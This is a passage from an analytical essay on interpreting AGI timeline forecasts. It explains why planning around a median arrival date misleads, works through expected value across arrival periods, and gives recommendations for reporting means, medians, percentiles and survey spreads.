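The charity in the opening example does some good every year until AGI arrives, so a delay beyond the median adds to its total. In the half of cases where AGI arrives within ten years, the charity works for 5.2 years on average. In the other half, it works for 20.7 years on average, because many of those cases run to the 30-year limit. The average across both halves is 13 years.

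Using the mean arrival time of 16.5 years instead of the median doesn't help, because the mean includes years after the thirtieth, when the charity would have stopped anyway. With a limit of 10 years instead of 30, the expected working life is 7.6 years, so the median is too high rather than too low. At a limit of about 16 years, the median happens to be right.

Using a median arrival year can give the wrong expected value when value doesn't change linearly with the arrival date, even if the median equals the mean. Suppose AGI will arrive in either 5 or 15 years, with equal probability, so that 10 years is the mean and, by the usual convention, the median. A charity that will operate until AGI arrives, but for at most 10 years, will operate for either 5 or 10 years, an average of 7.5. Assuming AGI arrives in 10 years gives 10, which is too high. A network of researchers that doubles in size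 every five years until AGI arrives will grow to either 2 or 8 times its present size, an average of 5. Here the same assumption gives 4, which is too low.

Using the mean arrival date in an expected-value calculation gives too high an answer if value levels off as arrival gets later, and too low an answer if value rises faster and faster. This is Jensen's inequality. The mean date gives the right answer only when value rises in a straight line. Using the median date adds a second error, from the gap between the median and the mean, which may cancel the first or add to it.

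Ord's 80% also depends on when the book's benefits arrive. It assumes that the book has had its full effect by year 5. Suppose a book does a steady amount of good each year from year 5 to year 30, unless AGI arrives first. Without AGI, that would be 25 years of benefit. In the worked example, the expected benefit is 8.4 years, or about a third of that. On the same forecast, a book whose whole effect came in year 5 would keep 76% of its value. So an author who wants to know how much AGI reduces a book's value has to decide whether readers act on it once or benefit for decades.

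### Counting every period

An analyst can avoid all these errors by splitting the forecast into periods, estimating what the project is worth if AGI arrives in each one, multiplying each value by the probability of that period and adding up the results. The table does this for two invented projects that cost the same: a quick piece of safety research, ready within months but soon out of date, and a school for AI policy staff that needs eight years before its first graduates have any influence. The probabilities come from the worked example, with years counted from December 2026.

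| AGI arrives | Probability | Research: value | Probability × value | School: value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by the end of 2030 | 18% | 60 | 10.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2031–2034 | 23% | 20 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2035–2041 | 25% | 5 | 1.3 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2042 or later | 34% | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10.2 |
| Expected value | | | 16.7 | | 12.7 |

If each project costs $1 million, the bottom row is an expected value per million dollars, which a funder can compare with other such figures.

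The research has an expected value about 30% higher than the school's, because over 90% of the research's value comes from the chance that AGI arrives before 2035. Someone who plans for the median, December 2036, looks only at the third row, where the school is worth twice as much as the research, and so dismisses work that is meant for early arrival.

An early median leads to the opposite mistake. If the median were 5 years instead of 10, it would fall in the second row, where the school is worth nothing. The school's true expected value would be 5.9 units, against 31 for the research. The planner would correctly choose the research, but would also choose it over a school six times as good, which would have a higher expected value than the research.

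Governments can go wrong by planning for a single convenient date. Ord contrasts a minister who hears that experts are unsure and picks such a date with a mayor whose town lies near a volcano. If some experts say it could erupt within a year and others say ten, the mayor needs both an evacuation plan for an early eruption and earthworks to divert the lava from a later one. Planning only for the most likely period isn't much better. The most likely presidential term in Kokotajlo's forecast had only a 35% chance, so a plan for that term alone would probably be for the wrong one.

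A few details can change the answer:

- The periods should break where the value changes. A project that pays off in 12 years needs a break at 12 years, because AGI in 2036 would make it useless and AGI in 2041 wouldn't.
- "Never" needs its own row. With a 10% chance of never, the other probabilities shrink by a tenth and the research falls to 15.0. If the school would be worth 30 units in a world without AGI, its total rises to 14.5, almost level.
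- A published value per dollar may already allow for early arrival. Someone who then multiplies it by the chance of being in time has subtracted the same risk twice.

The forecast must also be about the event that ends the project's usefulness. Ord forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the speed of scientific progress, because most plans need to produce results before then. An AI that only passes a set of tests might leave a policy school as useful as before. Ord complains that many forecasters estimate when people *could* build such systems rather than when they *will*. If governments agree to wait, a slow project gains the extra years, whether or not the technology was ready. The AI Futures Project's November statement that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so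 a planner who uses it has to account for the chance of one. If the chance of arrival in 2027 were 60% without a slowdown, and there were a 20% chance of a slowdown that prevented it, the overall chance would be 48%.

### Should effort lean towards early arrival?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most popular comment on *Broad Timelines*. He accepts that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should still work on the assumption that AGI is near. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five. Halving the median of the worked curve makes it fit both figures almost exactly. With the halved median, a 12-year project keeps about 19% of its value.

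Greenblatt's main argument, though, is that people have more influence if AGI arrives early. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each one counts for more. The world will also look more like today's, which makes it easier to design useful work. The risk is higher, which Greenblatt thinks gives most projects more to accomplish. People also think more clearly about concrete, immediate tasks. Finally, Greenblatt expects work aimed at early arrival to stay useful if AGI comes late, more than work aimed at late arrival would if AGI comes early.

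These claims are about the value columns of the table, where the research is already worth 60 units if AGI comes by 2030 and only 5 if it comes around 2038. They don't depend on treating a median as a deadline. Someone who finds Greenblatt convincing should use the same procedure but put larger numbers in the early rows, and perhaps something above zero in the last row for research that stays useful.

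When Robert Wiblin read the comment out in the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord agreed with nearly all of it and admitted he had concentrated too much on the risk of finishing late. But he said the argument doesn't apply to everyone. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 can't bring that influence forward to 2028. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing a different approach to alignment that could offer stronger guarantees, and Ord thinks it would be a mistake to tell him to drop it for something quicker. People like these can contribute little in the early rows, even if those rows are valuable to a researcher who can start tomorrow.

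Ord recommends a division of labour in which people who are well placed to do something now carry on, and people with rare chances to build something over a decade take them. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once AI is taken into account. This implies that about half of these people should switch, so Ord concedes a lot to Greenblatt.

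Ord was frustrated by blanket advice that everyone should do only work with demonstrable results within 12 months, though Wiblin had not heard anyone go that far. Arrival dates alone could hardly justify such a rule. Even on a forecast as short as Greenblatt's, a project that produces results in two years has only an 18% chance of being too late. The advice would make sense only if work done in the first year were far more influential than later work.

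Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines whether that advantage exists. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It uses "leverage" to mean the good a given strategy would do in a scenario, which is then multiplied by the scenario's probability. Early arrival has the advantages Greenblatt lists, while later arrival gives people time to learn more and gather resources. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large.

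Forethought adds a consideration that both sides had mostly left out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one, and that too may depend on the date. Two of its researchers estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, bad values and failures of collective judgment, and multiplied them. A future without a takeover came out 29% more valuable with arrival in 2035 than in 2027 on one researcher's figures, and 54% more valuable on the other's. Both put 2045 well below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. (One set of probabilities for 2045 multiplies to 0.16, not the 0.14 that Forethought prints, but 2035 still comes out highest.)

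The resulting advice differs by occupation. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately on preventing a takeover should probably focus on early arrival, because they can reduce the risk much more in that scenario. Funders should focus on a date closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. People trying to improve the future in other ways should tentatively focus on 2045. These estimates are rough, and Forethought says it could easily have ranked the short scenario above the medium one if it had made them on a different day.

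Forethought leaves the scenario probabilities to the reader, and they can outweigh the other factors. On its figures, if 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, a researcher should favor 2027 when the risk reduction in that scenario is at least about 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as in 2035. If 2035 is twice as likely, the reduction has to be 2.6 to 3.1 times as large. This comparison suits only projects that work in a single scenario. A project with moderate value in all three scenarios can beat one that is excellent only in the best scenario, so the last step in the table is to add each project's value across the scenarios.

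Unlike Greenblatt, the older forum post *When you plan according to your AI timelines …* leans towards later dates. For planning, it uses a median of roughly 30 years, conditional on humanity eventually aligning AGI. This condition makes the median later because futures in which alignment succeeds tend to be ones with more time. But the chance of success in a future is a poor guide to how much a project would change that chance. Suppose AGI is equally likely in 5 or 30 years, with a 20% chance of success in the first case and 80% in the second. Counting only successes puts 80% of the weight on 30 years. If a project would add 10 percentage points to the chance of success in the early case and 5 in the late one, two thirds of its expected benefit still comes from the early case.

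### Many warnings, few published cases

People who work on AI risk often warn against planning around a median, but there is no known published career plan, giving strategy or grant decision that openly uses a median AGI year in an expected-value calculation. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* reports often hearing "good rationalists" talk as though the median were the whole estimate. Wiblin lists "consuming point estimates and discarding the error bars" among 14 mistakes that Ord sees people make about timelines, but neither Wiblin nor the commenter names anyone who made a decision that way.

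The closest cases only partly match this misreading. Ord decided for a time against writing another book because AGI might arrive too soon, but doesn't say that a median was the reason, and a median of 2038 would have left plenty of time. Hazem's estimate of the value of an AI safety career puts a single AGI date into a nonlinear function, but only to set a lower bound. The 30-year planner at least intended to use a spread of dates around the median.

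People rarely write down the calculations behind their career decisions, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence of how common the mistake is in private. Someone who turns down a six-year project because "AGI is coming in five" has no reason to record whether that five years was a median or a mean.

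## How to report figures so that they can be compared

Most of the misreadings described so far began when someone published a number without saying whether it was a mean or a median. To find out, a reader has to work through five questions and sometimes many old posts, while the publisher can usually state it in a few words.

### Say what the number is

The word "mean" or "median" belongs in the same sentence as the number, because people who quote the number usually leave out the footnote. "Our median for AGI is 2036" takes no more words than "Our forecast for AGI is 2036", and it stops readers from mistaking 2036 for the mean or the most likely year.

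Many readers don't know what a median is, though. Much of the evidence comes from cancer medicine, where survival times are skewed much like AGI forecasts. *Communicating prognosis in early breast cancer* (Lobb, Butow and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey of 100 Australian women recently diagnosed with the disease. One question asked what a doctor means by saying that the median time for a cancer to return is about five years. Only 27% answered correctly, 43% thought the doctor meant the average time, and 20% said they didn't understand the word. The paper describes the other 10% in words that match the correct answer, probably by mistake, but counting them as correct would bring the total to only 37%. Yet 86% of the women correctly answered a question about the absolute risk of relapse.

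A median can be worded as a chance: "AGI is as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2036 (our median)." The term in brackets helps readers compare the figure with others. However, plain wording doesn't guarantee understanding. *Cancer patients' preferences for written prognostic information provided outside the clinical context* reports that most participants said they understood statistics better in plain language, but warns that some may still misunderstand.

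A forecaster who reports a most likely year should also give its probability. In the worked example, where AGI has a median of 10 years and a σ of 1, the forecaster would write, "2030 is the most likely single year, at 6.5%, but there is an 82% chance that AGI comes later." This is longer than giving the year alone, but few people would read it as a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2030.

### Give at least two points for a date

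A date labelled as a mean or median still doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. To show that, a report can give either two percentiles or the chances of arrival by two fixed years. In the worked example, the 10th percentile for AGI's arrival is autumn 2029 and the 90th is the end of 2062. The same forecast gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 63% chance by the end of 2040.

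Giving probabilities for fixed years usually makes later comparisons easier, because next year's forecast can use the same years. It also allows for the possibility that AGI never arrives. A 10% chance of "never" lowers the two figures to 16% and 57%. However, the publisher has to choose years for which forecasts differ, since two people who give 97% and 99% for 2100 may disagree completely about 2035. The publisher should also say whether the question fixed the years or the probabilities, because ESPAI's respondents gave median dates twenty years apart depending on which was fixed.

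AI Impacts' reanalysis of ESPAI offers three model sentences, written by Tom Adamczewski, that all leave out the 50% year. The longest gives automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, then describes how much the experts disagree, with the middle half giving probabilities from 25% to 100% for 2103. The second omits the disagreement and calls automation "unlikely (20%)" by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. The shortest describes full automation as "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103".

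The second version is best for general use. The shortest version omits the probability, so readers can't tell that the forecast leaves a 40% chance of a date outside the range. It also uses "most likely", which is how people describe a mode. "There is a 60% chance that full automation will become feasible between 2048 and 2103" is only slightly longer.

Leaving out the 50% year can also mislead readers, who may take the midpoint of the two dates instead. With Adamczewski's dates the error is small, since the midpoint is about 2075 and the median is 2073. In the worked example, however, the midpoint between the 10th and 90th percentiles is 2046, more than nine years after the median. A lopsided forecast should therefore include the median as a third number.

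### Show the spread of a survey

A survey report should give the median, the mean, the quartiles and the exact question. For the five researchers in the earlier example, who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, one sentence is enough: "Asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction, five researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 15.6%, with the middle half of answers between 2% and 10%." Readers who have only the mean or only the median of another survey can then compare it with the matching figure. They can also see that the mean is above the upper quartile, which shows that a few high answers have raised it.

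Without the exact question, readers can't tell whether two surveys asked about the same event, deadline and conditions, so it is worth including even though it takes up the most space.

When respondents estimate the year something will happen, a few answers of "never" can make the mean useless, as happened in ESPAI. The median and quartiles are more useful, reported with the number of people who answered "never" and how the analysts treated that answer.

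A survey team that wants to compare its results with someone else's should also pool them by the same rule. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* did this with a survey of Americans, combining their answers by the method of the 2016 expert survey. The 50% date was 2026 for the public and 2061 for the experts. It also cites a 2018 survey by Walsh, in which the median answer was 2061 among experts and 2039 among non-experts. The two expert dates match partly by luck, because one comes from an averaged curve and the other is a median answer. For the same reason, the 13-year gap between the non-expert dates doesn't measure how far the two groups of non-experts disagreed.

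### Say how often the money achieves nothing

A cost-effectiveness estimate for work on rare catastrophes needs the mean as its headline figure. Beside it, the publisher should print the median, the chance of no effect, the chance of harm, and the share of the mean that comes from the best 1% of runs. The summary for the invented megaproject described earlier would read: "On average, the project produces 16,500 units of good. Its median result is zero. It has no effect in 97.3% of runs and does harm in 0.8%. The best 1% of runs account for 61% of the mean."

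If a project always produced 16,500 units, the best 1% of cases would account for 1% of the mean. A share close to 100% means that the estimate depends on a few extreme runs and may need many more runs to stabilize. The share can exceed 100% because harmful cases subtract from the mean. For example, the best 2% of the megaproject's cases account for 115% of its mean.

Reporting more than the mean helps even a funder who maximises expected value and thinks only the mean should affect the decision, because that funder still has to judge whether the mean is reliable. More cautious funders will want to know how bad the result could be. It does take some extra work, since an analyst who multiplied single numbers together now needs a simulation or a list of outcomes.

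### Change one thing at a time

A forecast can appear to move because its publisher has changed the statistic, the milestone or the conditions. The AI Futures Project compares medians with medians in its quarterly updates, so the statistic stays the same. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues also clarified that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A publisher who adds such a condition for the first time should recalculate the previous forecast under it. Otherwise readers will mistake the effect of the new condition for a change of mind.

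Rounding can also produce a false change. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was "around 2030" in November 2025 and December 2030 two months later. The project plots a forecast that gives only a year at the middle of that year, so its graph shows a delay of about five months that may just be rounding. Recording every forecast to the month would solve this but would make rough guesses look precise.

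In a table, each column should hold only one statistic. The table that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, after newspapers had mixed up its figures, is a good example. The top row names the milestone and the second row names the statistic, with a separate column for each statistic. The remaining rows separate the authors' overall forecasts from the outputs of each version of their model. The notes explain that a median-parameter run doesn't apply to an overall forecast, so the table gives none. With this layout, the table is so wide that readers have to scroll sideways to see it all.

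The AI Futures Project's other remedy, changing the default inputs on its model's website to Kokotajlo's, probably reaches more people than a wide table does. For errors that still get through, a commenter on the project's post recommended writing directly to the reporters and their editors. The project had used each publication's general contact address.

### Can ordinary readers use three numbers?

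A reader of Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* asked how to discuss AGI forecasts with friends who don't think in statistics. The reader had tried "between 2030 and 2040", but people seemed to find it vague and unhelpful. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another commenter proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, since American universities report SAT scores similarly and families seem to understand them. The first reader guessed that three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people. They came closest to agreeing on two numbers, the 25th and 75th percentiles.

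Cancer patients seem able to cope with more than a single figure. Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2022), in *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer*, cite their earlier survey of 505 people with experience of cancer, in which 88% preferred to hear worst-case, most likely and best-case survival times and only 5% preferred a single median. In the trial itself, 33 oncologists estimated a median for each of 222 patients, and a web tool turned it into three ranges. The worst case was less than a quarter of the median, the most likely case was half to double the median, and the best case was at least three times the median. Of the patients who returned a questionnaire, 91% found the ranges helpful and 96% said they made sense. But the trial had no comparison group and didn't test what patients had understood.

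The ranges were well calibrated, with 51% of patients' survival times falling within their "most likely" range. They also fit the worked example, since the quartiles of a lognormal forecast with a σ of 1 are almost exactly half and double the median. However, AI forecasters shouldn't use the same multiples. Ord's median is 12 years away, which would put the best case (here, the latest arrival) at 36 years or more, but Ord's 90th percentile is 100 years.

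Kirkebøen (2019), in *The median isn't the message*, tested how 177 healthy students understood a prognosis. Those who got an explicit description of the long tail understood the variation in survival more realistically than those who did not. Doctors rarely offer that description unprompted. Kirkebøen showed Norwegian doctors a survival curve in which half the patients died within three years but 3% were still alive after 20. Only 8 of the 47 who answered a hypothetical patient in their own words mentioned the long-term survivors. When other doctors chose between two prepared answers, 49 of 67 picked the one that described these survivors. A forecaster who wants journalists to mention the tail should therefore give them a finished sentence that describes it.

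Readers can misinterpret ranges too. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which people read that a chemical's most likely cancer risk was 1 in a million but could be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half thought the highest number was the correct one. In another experiment, adding a best estimate to a range led more people to picture a bell curve, with the middle values the most likely. That helps when a forecast is symmetric, but readers of AGI forecasts also need to be told that the range extends much further after the best estimate than before it.

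Adding a numerical range to a figure may not reduce readers' trust in it, though many publishers fear it will. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Average trust in the number was 4.52 when it stood alone and 4.31 when a numerical range followed it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. It fell to 3.51 when the text said only that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The unemployment range was narrow, at about 5% either way, so the result may not apply to forecasts whose ranges span decades. But doubling the width of the range in a second experiment made little difference.

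Vague words also mean different things to different people. When Lobb and colleagues asked their patients to describe a 30% risk, 17% called it high or very high, 34% medium and 49% low. Readers would probably disagree at least as much about what Ord's "can't rule out" means. A version with numbers, based on Ord's forecast, is just as short: "There's about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI by 2031, and even odds by 2038."

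Forecasters can give different audiences different amounts of detail. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, sorts readers into entry, informed and technical levels and gives separate advice for each. An AI forecaster could put two numbers in the press release, three to five in the article and the full distribution in an appendix. Some of this guidance rests on judgment because the evidence was thin, and none of these experiments used AI forecasts. Patients also have far more reason to pay attention than someone skimming the news.

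### A year that sounds like a promise

Readers can mistake a year given without a probability for a firm prediction, as critics of *AI 2027* complained. An early year is still worth mentioning, because a danger with a 20% chance of arriving soon deserves attention. "A one-in-five chance by the end of 2027" conveys both the urgency and the doubt, and it will still have been a reasonable estimate if the danger hasn't arrived by then.

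A date with a probability attached, such as "one in five by 2030", makes a weaker headline than a bare year, but bare years may not be very persuasive either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to see no date. Only the 2060 version significantly increased people's worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it seemed more believable. Menon and Zhang didn't test a version with a probability, so their experiment doesn't show whether "one in five by 2030" would have worried people more than "2030".

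### Do probabilities claim too much?

A different objection is that nobody knows enough to give any probability of catastrophe. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance.

In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence guarantees a star on only one of the six sides, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. It rules out a star on only two sides, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two measures your ignorance, which you would not show if you reported only 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen, as you might otherwise do.

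An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe could be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't, with no ignorance. The same 25% could also come from 0.1% certainty that it will happen, 0.3% certainty that it won't, and 99.6% ignorance. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Lohn shows that two groups whose probabilities are 0.1% and 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

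Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This is good advice, and a publisher can follow it by adding a short phrase after the figure, such as "25%, based almost entirely on theoretical arguments".

Publishing Belief and Plausibility as numbers is harder to recommend, because the combined figures depend on how each expert's remaining uncertainty is treated. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if the remaining 85% and 80% count as ignorance. If they count as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined figure is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn acknowledges this dependence as an important shortcoming.

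Converting back to a probability also causes problems, because Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance. It divides the certainty for a claim by the total certainty for and against it. In the brief's courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect, which gives 80% certainty of guilt and 0% certainty of innocence. The formula then gives a 100% probability of guilt, although Lohn writes that there is no basis for saying how far above 80% the probability should be.

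A funder calculating expected lives saved needs a single probability to multiply by. A range of 0.1% to 99.7% would put the expected deaths among 8 billion people anywhere from 8 million to almost 8 billion, which is too wide to rank projects with.

### A mixed table and its correction

Suppose a newsletter prints this table under the heading "What the experts expect". All the figures are invented.

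| Estimate | Figure |
|---|---|
| AGI, according to group A | 2030 |
| AGI, according to group B | 2034 |
| Risk of human extinction from AI | 12% |
| Lives saved per $1 million by a safety project | 60 |

A reader would wrongly conclude that group A expects AGI four years before group B, that a typical expert sees a 12% risk, and that $1 million will save about 60 lives.

Group A's figure of 2030 is the peak of its forecast, a lognormal curve with a σ of 1.2. Group B's figure of 2034 is the median of its forecast, which has a σ of 0.75. Both groups count from December 2026 and are certain that AGI will come. The 12% figure is the mean of nine researchers' answers: 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 65%. The project costs $1 million and has a 97% chance of no effect, a 2% chance of saving 1,000 lives, a 0.5% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.5% chance of causing 2,000 deaths.

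With that information, the newsletter could have printed this:

| Estimate | Spread across | Most likely | Median | Mean | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, group A | possible dates | 2030 | 2043 | 2061 | 2034–2064 |
| AGI, group B | possible dates | 2031 | 2034 | 2037 | 2031–2040 |
| Extinction risk | nine researchers | 1% | 4% | 12% | 1%–10% |
| Lives saved per $1 million | possible results | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0–0 |

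Group A's median is nine years later than group B's, not four years earlier. Group A also gives AGI a lower chance by the end of 2030 (12% against 18%) and 2040 (44% against 77%). Group A's forecast peaks slightly earlier only because it is so spread out.

A note under the table should give the survey's exact question. It should also state that the project has no effect in 97% of cases and causes deaths in 0.5%, and that the best 1% of cases account for 92% of the mean. Readers should directly compare only the first two rows, because only those measure the same quantity.

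If group A gave AGI a 10% chance of never arriving, its median would move to 2046 and the newsletter would have to enter "none" for its mean. If group A had published only its most likely year, the newsletter couldn't have filled in the rest of the row and should have entered "not published", because a most likely year of 2030 fits a median of 2032 if σ is 0.5 and 2043 if σ is 1.2.
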